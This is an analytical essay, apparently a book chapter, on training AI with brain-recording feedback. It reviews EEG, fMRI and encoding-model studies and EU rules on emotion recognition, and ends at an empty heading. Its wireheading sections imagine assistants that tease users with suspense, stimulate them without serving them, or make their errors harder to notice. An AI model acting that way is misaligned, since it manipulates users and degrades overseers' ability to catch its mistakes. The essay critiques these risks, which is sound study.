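*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) starts from the fact that everything people deliberately write, say or click originates in their brains, so their actions are a partial record of their brain activity. Donoso hypothesizes that a brain scan, which is also a partial record, captures some of what the actions leave out. Suppose two users give the same answer a thumbs-up, one because it delighted her and the other because it was short. Their brain activity may differ even though their ratings don't.

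Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would add brain recordings to the ratings that developers use now. An fMRI scanner could record several regions involved in valuing things, including the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, which responds to expected rewards, and part of the prefrontal cortex that tracks the value of things of any kind. Some of these responses are automatic, so the user wouldn't have to do or intend anything. Because scans are expensive, Donoso would use them only for a few training steps where they matter most.

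Another argument for brain data is that it could capture more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A joke can be funny, embarrassing and slightly disgusting at once, and few people could score everything they read on fifteen scales. A good enough recording might supply all the scores together. The developer would first have to learn what embarrassment looks like in a recording, probably by showing people embarrassing things and asking how they felt. Recording would also cost much more than asking users for a mark out of ten, and some of the relevant brain regions lie too deep for electrodes on the scalp to record well.

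Companies have an interest in these ideas. Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, and in the podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, Thorsten Zander, a professor and co-founder of Zander Labs, discusses how brain signals could help AI understand what people truly value.

The argument that actions are only part of brain activity applies only to a complete record of the brain, which nobody has. EEG locates activity poorly, while fMRI is slow and requires the person to lie still. A real recording can therefore miss what is obvious from someone's actions, such as which button they pressed.

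### Judging images with EEG

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, wanted to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as people with the nerve disease ALS. Their ten participants were healthy young adults, who each judged 130 AI-generated images while wearing a cap with 64 electrodes. For each image, the participant read the prompt for five seconds, saw the prompt and image together for three seconds, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The participant then judged the image again, and the team discarded the trial if the two answers differed. It kept at most 50 satisfied and 50 unsatisfied trials per person from those that remained.

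The decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press to avoid activity from moving the finger. The best version, pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings, predicted the rating correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder was probably not just detecting finger movement, because accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas affected accuracy the least.

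Chang's team reached only 64% with mouse and gaze data, but choosing between two competent answers on an unfamiliar subject is much harder than judging the images in the EEG experiment. Many of that experiment's prompts tested known weaknesses of image generators, such as counting. One asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, and anyone can see when the number of ice cubes is wrong.

Discarding inconsistent ratings also made the task easier. If people were inconsistent about one image in five and the decoder could only guess at those, its accuracy over all images would be 0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 75%. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who hesitate don't produce a distinct brain response. Leaving out these cases is a reasonable way to test whether any signal exists, but a decoder in a real product would also have to handle hesitant users.

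The result also falls well short of the detailed approval that proponents hope for. Two seconds of raw recording from the 59 channels the team analysed contain 118,000 measurements. A rating that is equally likely to be positive or negative carries one bit of information. If a decoder is right 81% of the time for both kinds, its verdict recovers

1 + 0.81 × log₂(0.81) + 0.19 × log₂(0.19) ≈ 0.30 bits

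The verdict decoded from a brain recording contains less than a third of the information in the button press. A decoder that only recovers a yes or no, and does so less reliably than the button, can't measure preferences on a finer scale.

### Using the decoder to improve images

Zhang's team next used the decoder to decide when an image generator should try again. If the estimated chance of satisfaction was below 50%, a language model that can process images compared the picture with the prompt and rewrote the latter, and the generator made a new picture. This could happen up to five times. Five people judged the results. With OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, the share of images that satisfied them rose from 65% to 92%, and with the open model Stable Diffusion XL it rose from 3% to 28%.

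The decoder may have caused these gains by picking out good images, or the rewriting may have improved the images regardless of the EEG. Suppose rewriting has no effect, so each new GPT-4o image still has a 65% chance of satisfying the user, and the decoder correctly judges 81% of both good and bad images. Out of 100 images, it accepts about 53 good ones and 7 bad ones, so about 89% of the accepted images are good. Selection alone could therefore explain most of the rise. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same assumptions give a final success rate of only about 10%, so rewriting probably caused much of the gain there.

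Scores rose steadily over the five rounds, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the EEG was guiding the improvement. But scores might rise in the same way if the system always rewrote the prompt five times. The EEG affected only whether to continue, and the language model worked out what to change from the prompt and the picture. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a comparison system that rewrote prompts just as often but without EEG.

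### Adding EEG to text

Most people use an assistant by reading its answers. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The researchers paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and trained a decoder, based on Meta's Llama 3, to score the positive sentence higher. The decoder ranked 79.3% of pairs correctly from the text alone and 82.9% when it also had the EEG for each word. Accuracy fell to 75.4% when the researchers replaced the EEG with random numbers.

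Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's outputs as preference pairs to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews with DPO. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o, GPT-2's reviews were about as positive as those of a model trained on human sentiment ratings. The trained model even turned hostile openings into positive reviews. When one opening questioned the need for a 77-minute film, the model continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the film.

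The experiment shows that a decoder using readers' EEG can supply training labels, but these labels don't describe what the readers preferred. A positive sentence counted as better even if the reader enjoys harsh reviews. Since the sentiment is in the text, a better text model could have found the right labels without the EEG. The recordings may have made up for a decoder that was poor at recognising sentiment.

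Random numbers are a weak control, because they made the decoder worse than it was with the text alone. A stricter test would pair each sentence with the same reader's EEG from another sentence. Researchers could also use another reader's EEG from the same sentence. If the decoder did equally well with that EEG, the recordings would probably contain information about the sentence and little about the individual reader.

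*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to the preference data that developers use. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained some information about people's preferences and matched them better than AI labels did. But adding the EEG to existing reward models did not improve their predictions. Real EEG beat noise here too, so a signal can pass this control without improving on the reward models a developer already has.

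### Watching machines make mistakes

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used an fNIRS headband to record 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a landing spacecraft, and a bird flying between pipes in the game Flappy Bird. When people only watched, the machine performed well until a random point, then started choosing bad actions. The decoder had to distinguish good performance from bad using five to seven seconds of recording.

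The team scored its decoders with F1, which is 100% for a decoder that makes no mistakes and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The average was 67% for telling good from bad performance (chance gives 50%) and 46% for telling three grades apart (chance gives 33%). The blood-flow response takes five to seven seconds to appear, and a reader would get through another 20 to 28 words in that time. This makes it even harder than with skin conductance to tell which part of an answer caused the response. The team has not yet trained a machine on the signal.

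EEG is faster and can pick up an error-related potential, a brief electrical response that occurs when people notice a mistake. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a decoder to recognise this response in an existing set of recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make errors. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of them, but hardly better than chance for some. They then used the decoder to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. At each step, the reward from the EEG was

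reward = 1 − estimated probability of an error response

and they added it to rewards for finishing the task without collisions.

| Reward used in training | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task and avoiding collisions | 0% |
| The same, plus the decoded EEG | 39% |
| The same, plus a hand-made reward for following a good path | 54% |

However, nobody watched this robot arm. The researchers replayed the old recordings during the simulation, so the simulation determined which recording the decoder received at each moment. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from an unreliable decoder, but it doesn't test whether a viewer's reactions would have taught it the right things. Kim and colleagues suggest that the arm took less direct routes than the one with the hand-made reward because it was following people's preference for avoiding obstacles. The recordings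 can't have contained that preference, since the people recorded never saw these obstacles.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports further runs in which the robot arm did best with the highest of three weights on the EEG reward. That result has the same limitation. When real viewers are bored, distracted or mistaken, a higher weight will also increase the effect of their errors.

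An error response depends on the person noticing the error. Such responses suit robots because a wrong movement happens at a definite moment and the viewer can see it. But a reader may accept a false date in an assistant's answer without hesitation. Similarly, the false booking confirmations in the simulations by Williams's team would probably not have triggered an error response in a real user.

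### The limits of calibration

All these decoders learned from labels that came from somewhere other than the brain.

| Experiment | Recording | What the decoder learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG from 10 people | Which button the person pressed |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG from 12 people | Which sentence is more positive |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | EEG from 21 people | Which answer in a pair is preferred |
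| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS from 25 people | How well the machine was performing |
| Kim and colleagues | EEG from 12 people | Whether the robot had made an error |

Accuracy measures how often a decoder agrees with its labels, so it can't show that the decoder has found something the labels missed. Suppose a user presses "satisfied" for 100 answers, but 10 of those presses are only out of politeness. A decoder that detects her real satisfaction perfectly will disagree with those 10 ratings and score 90%. A decoder that also detects her politeness and predicts every button press will score 100%, so it will look better to a developer who goes by accuracy.

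A decoder can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because random errors such as misclicks average out over many trials, though consistent errors such as overly polite ratings don't. But the developer can't confirm that the decoder is more accurate by testing it on more labels of the same kind.

In the experiments by Santaniello's and Kim's teams, the labels reflected the performance shown, not the viewers' opinions of it. A viewer who hadn't noticed that the spacecraft was off course still counted as having seen a bad performance. A decoder trained on such labels may be useful for detecting failures, but a developer could get the same labels more easily from the simulation itself.

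### An experiment that could show more

Researchers need a later judgement to test whether brain data contain information that ratings miss. They could record EEG while people read an assistant's advice, then ask for a rating straight away. A month later, after the participants had acted on the advice, the researchers would ask which answers they would want again. One model would predict these later judgements from the text, ratings, reading times and gaze, and a second model would use the same information plus the EEG.

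If the second model predicted better for people outside its training data, the EEG would have added information that the ratings and cheaper signals lacked. The researchers should also repeat the test with mismatched recordings, as in the stricter controls for *Cognitive Feedback*. Even a clear success would apply only to what the later judgement measures.

Cases where the rating and the decoder disagree are the most informative. Suppose ratings match users' considered preferences 95% of the time, the decoder matches them 81% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 answers they would disagree about 221 times, and the rating would be right in about 180 of those cases, so a developer who trusted the brain recording over the rating would usually be wrong. The decoder could still help identify ratings worth checking, because the rating would be wrong in 18% of the disagreements,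 compared with 5% of all answers.

None of the experiments separates wanting from liking. A single "satisfied" button can't distinguish the two, and neither can a label for positive sentences or for a robot's errors. Researchers would have to ask people separately how much they enjoyed an answer and how much they wanted another, and include situations in which the two differ. They could then train a decoder to predict each one and check whether it tells them apart.

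### From brain activity to a mental state

Donoso's proposal also includes an approach that doesn't need decoders trained on ratings. If researchers already know which brain regions respond to value, they might be able to read a user's valuation directly from activity in those regions. Inferring a mental state from brain activity in this way is called reverse inference. Donoso acknowledges that it isn't straightforward, citing Poldrack (2006), but considers it a valid approach that researchers can test and improve.

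The difficulty is that most brain regions take part in several mental processes. An experiment may show that a region becomes active when people are pleased, but that doesn't mean they are pleased whenever it is active. By Bayes' rule,

P(pleased | active) = P(active | pleased) × P(pleased) ÷ P(active)

The last term includes every other reason for the region to be active. Donoso's survey of the ventral striatum lists reward prediction, effort, novelty-seeking and the confirmation of a new rule. An answer could therefore activate the region because it is new to the reader, even if she didn't find it helpful.

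Suppose a brain region responds to 80% of pleasing answers, 80% of answers that are novel but unwelcome, and 10% of all other answers. In a laboratory test of 100 answers, 50 are pleasing, 5 are novel but unwelcome, and 45 are neither. The region responds to 48.5 answers on average, 40 of them pleasing, so inferring from a response that the user was pleased is right 82% of the time. If the assistant later produces 50 pleasing answers, 40 that are novel but unwelcome, and 10 that are neither, the region responds to 73 on average. Only 40 of those are pleasing, so the same inference is right 55% of the time.

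Donoso suggests recording several regions at once to account for novelty, effort and similar influences. This would help to the extent that researchers can identify and measure the important influences. A decoder trained on patterns from across the brain improves on guessing from a single region because researchers can measure how often it is right. But that measured accuracy applies only to the mix of mental states in the test.

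Zhang and colleagues use reverse inference to interpret their decoder. Removing the electrodes at the front of the head reduced its accuracy most, from 80.7% to 75.9%, which they take as support for the view that the decoder relies on a high-level judgement of the image. The front of the brain is involved in judging value, but also in attention and in holding the prompt in mind while checking the picture against it. The decoder might therefore detect that a participant has found a mismatch, which usually goes with dissatisfaction in this experiment. That link may not hold elsewhere, since someone playing with an image generator might be delighted by a picture that ignores the prompt.

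### New people, movement and the laboratory

Brain recordings differ so much between people that a decoder often fails with a new person. Santaniello and colleagues trained decoders on single participants to distinguish good from bad performance. These decoders reached an F1 score of 79% for the person they were trained on, but none worked for anyone else. Decoders trained on groups did little better with new people, scoring between 44% and 54% depending on the task. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised the scores to between 52% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues also report that their decoder's performance is limited without calibration for each user.

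The robot study shows that decoders can sometimes transfer to new people. Kim and colleagues tested each person with a decoder trained on the other 11, and most of the 70% to 90% accuracies they reported come from this test. Responses to an obvious mistake at a known moment may vary less between people than judgements about how well a spacecraft is flying.

Calibration takes time and again requires explicit labels. It also won't make the decoder equally accurate for everyone. If a decoder is right 90% of the time for one user and 55% for another, the average reward for liked answers exceeds the average for disliked ones by 0.8 for the first user and 0.1 for the second. Each of the first user's reactions then pushes training eight times as strongly towards what that user likes. An assistant trained on many users' reactions would mostly learn the preferences of people whose brains are easy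 to decode, and the developer would have no reason to think they want the same things as everyone else.

Movement causes other errors. EEG electrodes pick up electrical signals from the eyes and facial muscles along with brain activity, and the electrodes at the front of the head are closest to the eyes. Zhang and colleagues set aside the channels dedicated to eye movement and filtered the remaining signals by frequency, but they don't describe a separate step to remove eye movements from the other channels. People searching a picture for the missing ice cube probably move their eyes differently from people who have seen that everything is there, so part of the decoder's success might come from eye movements, which a camera could record more cheaply. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG, but Santaniello and colleagues still list movement and noise among its limitations.

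People in laboratories are also more attentive than most users. In the image experiment, participants sat through five 12-minute blocks with breaks in between, and rated their attention at about 4 out of 5. Even so, some people who watched the spacecraft and Flappy Bird said it was boring, and the researchers suspect that boredom weakened the signal. A user at home may be cooking or listening to somebody else while reading an assistant's answer.

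Most of the participants were making a judgement, although proponents value brain signals because users wouldn't have to give one. Zhang's participants knew they would have to press a button, the readers in *Cognitive Feedback* had to work out each sentence's sentiment, and Santaniello's viewers were told to think about how well the machine was doing. People who read without such a task may not form a clear judgement. Zhang's decoder also learned from recordings timed backwards from the button press. A user who only reads doesn't press a button, so the developer would need another way to tell when, or whether, she made up her mind.

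## What optimising for brain responses could produce

A decoder can score an answer only after someone has read it in a scanner or under an EEG cap. An encoding model, which predicts the brain's response, needs scans only while researchers are building it. After that, it can score any number of answers that nobody has read. A developer could then search for answers that raise the predicted response, or train a model to produce them.

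Neuroscientists already search for stimuli that strongly activate particular parts of the brain, to find out what each part responds to. Their results give some idea of what an assistant might write if its reward came from a predicted brain response.

### How the search works

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used scans of people watching film clips. They ran each frame through Inception V3, a neural network trained to recognise objects, and kept about 78,000 numbers describing the network's internal activity. For every voxel, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its response from those numbers.

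The search starts from an image of random noise. The encoding model predicts how strongly the target voxels would respond to the image, and the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter that prediction. It adjusts the pixels to raise the prediction, then repeats this 2,500 times. Images made for a face-selective region contained recognisable parts of faces, although nobody had told the program to draw a face.

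*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a representation of the image instead of its pixels. It converts a starting photograph, such as one of a cat, into a list of numbers that captures its content. An encoding model predicts the brain response from the list, the program changes the numbers to raise the predicted response, and an image generator turns the final list into a picture. The target can also combine brain regions. When the program aimed for a strong response in a face region and a weak one in a scene region, it produced faces against plain backgrounds.

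Videos are harder to search because they can vary in so many more ways. Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, therefore use a method modelled on evolution. Each candidate is a prompt assembled from a menu of options for the subject, mood, lighting, camera movement and so on. A generator turns the prompt into a two-second video, which the encoding model scores:

score = average predicted response of the voxels in the target region

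The program keeps the best 30% of a population of 20 prompts, then creates the next generation by swapping parts between them and changing some options at random. To save computing time, it searches first for a good still image and then for the best way to make it move. In one test, every video had to start with the same two stacked discs of plasticine. When the program targeted a brain region involved in watching social interaction, the discs acquired face-like features and began to move in coordination.

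To train an assistant with this loop, a developer would replace the video generator with the assistant and choose a target brain region involved in reward. The encoding model would then score the assistant's answers during training, as P[Love] did for Meta's chatbot.

### Checking the results in real brains

A stimulus may score highly only because the search has found a weakness in the encoding model. The other two teams scanned people, but Tang and colleagues haven't scanned anyone watching their videos. They acknowledge that their results may reflect the model's biases as well as the brain's selectivity.

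Shinkle and Lescroart designed images to activate each of five visual regions of the brain and showed them to two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The differences were statistically significant in three regions for one person but in one region for the other. The researchers also made images using predicted brain responses averaged across four people, and showed them to a different four. Three regions responded significantly more to the images made for them, so the effect can carry over to people whose data weren't used to make the images.

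Chen and colleagues chose a more ambitious target, the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and isn't primarily a visual region. The pictures designed to increase its activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth. The pictures designed to reduce its activity showed buildings and vehicles, with no people. Six new participants viewed these pictures and ordinary photographs in a scanner.

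The exciting pictures raised amygdala activity compared with the neutral photographs the program had started from, but they raised it no more than 65 ordinary photographs that an encoding model had picked from a collection of 72,000. The quietening pictures lowered it slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some visual areas also responded more to the generated pictures than to the matching photographs, whether the aim was to raise or lower amygdala activity, possibly because the generated pictures had bright colours and textures.

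The team stopped each search early. A second encoding model, which hadn't guided the search, scored pictures from successive stages. The team used the first stage that reached 95% of the largest predicted change. Pictures from later stages tended to lose the features of their starting photographs and look alike. An assistant trained too long on such a score might likewise give very different users much the same answer.

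Sentences are closer to what an assistant produces. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) studied the language network, a set of brain regions that respond selectively to language. The researchers scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences and fitted a formula that predicts the network's response to a sentence from the internal activity of the language model GPT-2 XL. They then used the formula to score about 1.8 million existing sentences, and selected 250 predicted to excite the network and 250 predicted to quieten it.

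Three new people read these sentences mixed with the original 1,000. The network's response was 86% higher than average for the exciting sentences and 98% lower for the quietening ones. When four more people read the sentences grouped by type, the differences shrank to 13% and 57%. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

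The sentences that excited the language network included "Turin loves me not, nor will," and those that quietened it included "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. An assistant rewarded for exciting the network would probably learn to write strange, slightly broken sentences, and one rewarded for quietening it would write bland ones. Neither reward would make an assistant check whether its advice was right.

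The team also tried altering random sentences step by step to change the predicted response, much as the image programs do. In two people, the new sentences raised the network's response by 57%, but sentences altered to lower it did not. Many had turned into something like lists of words, which were absent from the encoding model's training data. This is an example of extremal Goodhart.

| Study | Stimuli and target | People scanned to check the effect | Result |
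|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Images for five visual regions | 2 in one test, 4 in another | Most regions responded most to their own images, but not always significantly |
| Chen and colleagues | Images for the amygdala | 6 | Raised the response but didn't clearly lower it |
| Tang and colleagues | Videos for visual regions | None | Predictions only |
| Tuckute and colleagues | Existing sentences for the language network | 3 in one test, 4 in another | Raised and lowered the response |

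### TRIBE v2 and the temptation to score headlines

These encoding models each cover one kind of material, but Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts responses across the brain to video, sound and text. It combines the internal activity of three existing AI models, one for each kind of input, and anyone can download it. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. They trained the model on 25 of these people, who had spent many hours in the scanner, and tested it on the rest.

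In the data set with the clearest recordings, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average brain response, about twice that of a typical participant's response. A developer who wanted to know how a group's brains respond to a film would therefore often learn more from the model than from scanning one more person. The model also reproduced classic findings, such as which regions respond to faces, places and written words.

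A hobbyist could easily build a headline scorer on TRIBE v2, which handles written text by first converting it to speech. The tool would add up the predicted brain activity for each of two headlines and rate the one with the higher total as more engaging. Meta didn't test whether higher predicted activity means a headline is more engaging. D'Ascoli and colleagues compared predicted brain activity with measured brain activity, not with what people clicked, chose or enjoyed. They also say the model is fundamentally limited because it treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model how the brain produces behaviour.

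*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that Meta's evaluation also lacked simpler checks on three of the best-established facts about the senses: early visual areas are laid out like a map of the visual field, the primary hearing area is arranged by pitch, and one visual area responds selectively to motion. The model averages its visual features across the picture, so it may have lost the information about where things appear. A developer who used it to choose where to put a button on a page could be optimising for noise.

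### Predicted brain activity and YouTube replays

Some people already use brain-encoding models to predict engagement, and Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, tested whether this works. They ran the published version of TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, including music, talks, comedy and cooking. For each second, they summarised the predictions for about 20,000 points on the brain's surface as

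overall response = √(average of the squared predictions)

Sahu and Pandey compared the result with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the parts of a video that viewers return to. They first removed each curve's overall trend, because viewers often replay the opening and the predicted response often fades over a clip. Two curves that both slope downwards will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

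The remaining correlation averaged 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness did about as well, at 0.04. Squaring the predictions treats a rise and a fall in activity alike, so the researchers also tried signed averages for regions linked to value and emotion. Those didn't predict replays either. The average predicted response also didn't identify which of the 48 videos had more views or likes.

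Their most useful warning is that a toolmaker who stopped at the first good result could honestly believe the tool worked. They trained a further model to predict replays from the full map of predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it hadn't seen. But a control that ignored the predicted brain activity and used the average replay curve of the other videos also reached 0.47. After a stricter correction for position, the trained model's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well as the right one.

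Sahu and Pandey suspect that the encoding model loses information by learning the average response of many people. The published version has no settings for individuals, so it predicts the same response for every viewer. A model of the visual input alone showed a faint sign of predicting which moments in a particular video people replayed. The predicted brain activity showed no such sign, but the difference was too small to settle the question.

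The test does not rule out a small effect, and it has three other weaknesses. All the videos were already popular, which makes it harder to detect what separates hits from failures. People may replay a moment because they missed a word, so replays are a poor measure of enjoyment. Most seriously, the predictions covered only the surface of the brain. They left out the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep inside the brain that has the best record of forecasting what people choose.

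### When brain activity does forecast choices

That record comes from measured brain activity. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted each person's decisions, but only nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects reached their funding goals online weeks later.

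Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, found a similar pattern for videos. They used brain scans and choices from 40 people in a laboratory to forecast which videos 992 people online would choose to watch. The laboratory choices explained 0.5% of the variation in the videos' popularity online. Activity in the same two brain regions explained 22%, though only the nucleus accumbens made a statistically significant contribution. Forecasts from brain activity were about as accurate for the online viewers who were least like the laboratory group in age and other characteristics.

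The formula behind the 22% was fitted to the same videos it explains, so the figure would probably be lower for new videos. The difference from the laboratory choices is still striking. Knutson's team suggests that the nucleus accumbens reflects an early emotional response that people share, while the medial prefrontal cortex brings in personal memories and circumstances. In support of this, participants' responses to the same video were more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

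If that explanation is right, this kind of forecasting works partly because it leaves out the more deliberate part of a choice. That's useful for predicting how many people will start a video, but a developer who wants to know what users would choose after reflection needs the deliberate part. These studies also forecast which item people will pick, and didn't measure whether they were glad afterwards.

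The YouTube test and the forecasting studies therefore suggest different ways this training could fail. If an encoding model doesn't track behaviour, training an assistant on its predictions will change the assistant's answers in ways unrelated to what users do. If it does track behaviour, the assistant may learn to produce what people click on and watch, with all the problems of using engagement as a reward.

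Each step from a prediction to the user's benefit also weakens the signal. Suppose the predicted response correlates at 0.4 with the real response, the real response at 0.5 with watching, and watching at 0.5 with benefit. If nothing else connects them, the correlations multiply, so the prediction correlates at 0.2 with watching and only 0.1 with benefit. A developer who already has records of what people watch can train a model on those directly. Like predicted gaze, a predicted brain response can't add information about an individual user.

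### The wireheading objection

None of these experiments trained an assistant to raise a measured or predicted brain response, though a company may have done so without publishing it. Of these experiments, *Cognitive Feedback* came closest, by training a GPT-2 model on labels that came partly from readers' EEG.

Researchers have used brain data to improve AI models without rewarding them for their effects on readers' brains. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites work in which training on fMRI responses to stories improved speech models. It also cites work in which adjusting language models' internal activity along directions shared with fMRI recordings raised their reasoning accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. These methods make some of a model's internal activity more like a brain's.

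The main objection to such a reward is that it invites wireheading. The term comes from the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's reward system directly, and here it means stimulating the user's reward response instead of serving the user. If training rewards activity in the nucleus accumbens, it favours solving the user's problem only as a way to produce that activity, and there may be easier ways.

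An assistant could change activity in a user's brain without a wire, through the words and pictures it chooses. The amygdala experiment shows that a program can find pictures that change activity in an emotional region of a stranger's brain. The pictures it found were faces with bared teeth. To raise activity in a reward region, an assistant might use suspense. The ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, responds to expected rewards, so promising good news before delivering any might be enough to activate it. Someone who asks whether her pension will cover her rent might then have to read three paragraphs about a surprising opportunity before she gets the answer.

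Such an assistant could also make users want it more without liking it more, as Robinson and Berridge propose happens with addictive drugs. A reward based on anticipation would favour tricks like the companion chatbots' hint that they had one more thing to say.

Ratings have a similar weakness, since they reward flattery, but a user can withhold a rating. If she notices that the assistant is teasing her and resents it, she can press thumbs-down, though her brain may still register excitement. When the brain response is predicted rather than measured, no user needs to be present, so the assistant could learn to tease without anyone having objected.

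A defender of neural feedback can reply that text is a weak stimulus compared with a drug or an electrode. The evidence partly supports this, because even pictures designed to excite the amygdala did no better than well-chosen photographs. But Chen and colleagues think encoding models fitted to one person might achieve more than their average model did. An assistant that talks to someone every day also has far more opportunities to affect them than a set of pictures shown twice, and even a weak effect matters if training consistently rewards it.

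Another reply is that developers could reward something other than excitement, such as a decoder's estimate of satisfaction or understanding, or could penalise the brief brain response people have when they notice an error. This avoids the crudest version of the problem, but it depends on decoders that can distinguish the right state from similar ones. Penalising noticed errors would also reward the assistant for making its errors harder to notice.

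Another possible defence is Donoso's proposal to add brain recordings to ratings and use the recordings for only a few training steps, which would limit how far the assistant could move towards stimulating its users. During those steps, though, the brain signal would still train the assistant to stimulate them, and the ratings would do little to counter this if users also liked the excitement at first.

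The objection is strongest against rewarding an assistant for activity in the brain's reward regions, because success by that measure is hard to distinguish from wireheading. It is much weaker against using brain recordings only to study a finished assistant. If readers' reward responses rose from one version to the next while their later judgements of its help got worse, the developer could detect a problem without having rewarded the assistant for causing it.

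## Testing, combining and limiting signals

A signal that would be dangerous to use as a reward can still be useful for checking a finished assistant. Before using a signal for either purpose, a developer has to find out whether the law allows it, how a model could raise it with little effort, and how far training can optimize it before users stop benefiting. The legal check comes first because it may rule out a signal before the developer spends money on sensors.

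### Which signals a developer may collect

The European Union's main rules are in the AI Act, which lawmakers amended in July 2026. The amended text, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. One of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, lists satisfaction among the emotions. A decoder that estimates satisfaction from a face, a voice or a heartbeat therefore fits the definition, while a count of thumbs ratings, clicks or copied passages normally doesn't.

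Brain recordings and mouse movements are less clear cases. The definitions don't mention EEG, but brain activity is physiological, so a decoder like the one Zhang's team built would probably count. In an example on its *Biometrics* page, the European Commission treats typing patterns as biometric data when a company uses them to guess customers' gender. By the same reasoning, mouse movements might count if a company used them to infer satisfaction.

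The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions but limit it to systems that use biometric data. An employer therefore can't point webcams at its programmers to measure how much a coding assistant frustrates them, but this ban doesn't stop the employer from analysing the complaints they type. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that authorities could enforce it from August 2025, while a Commission report gives August 2026. Both dates have passed. *Red Lines* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

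Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which will bring further duties from 2 December 2027. Some of the European Commission's examples closely resemble what an assistant's developer might want to do. In one, a game company tracks players' faces and gaze to find out which parts of a game need improving. In another, a call centre estimates customers' satisfaction from their voices. A device that only counts how often a news presenter smiles is outside the rules. Under the explanatory note, that exemption doesn't apply when the smiles are used to infer an emotion, so a developer who rewarded smiles as a sign of satisfaction couldn't rely on it.

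Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have also had to tell the people it observes, no later than their first encounter with it, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* adds that this notice need not explain the system's purpose. A user could therefore be told that the camera reads her mood but not that the readings are used to train the next model. The company must also meet the separate requirements of EU data protection law.

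The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory study with volunteers would normally fall outside it, while a webcam trial in a live product would not. Other EU law still applies to both.

Another ban covers assistants that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair users' ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An effect on behaviour is enough, even if nobody intended it, but it is less clear how a court would apply "purposefully" to a habit that a model picked up in training. A companion that only delays a user's goodbye would probably not cause enough harm to be banned.

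Some countries protect brain data specifically. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "brain activity and the information derived from it", according to the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. That wording appears to cover a decoder's output as well as the recording. For medical brain implants, the essay proposes decoding the signal on the patient's own device and sending out only the resulting commands. A developer could adapt this by having a headset send only a satisfaction score. Less private data would leave the headset, but the developer could no longer check the recording to see whether the score came from pleasure or an eyelid twitch.

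### Listing the shortcuts before training

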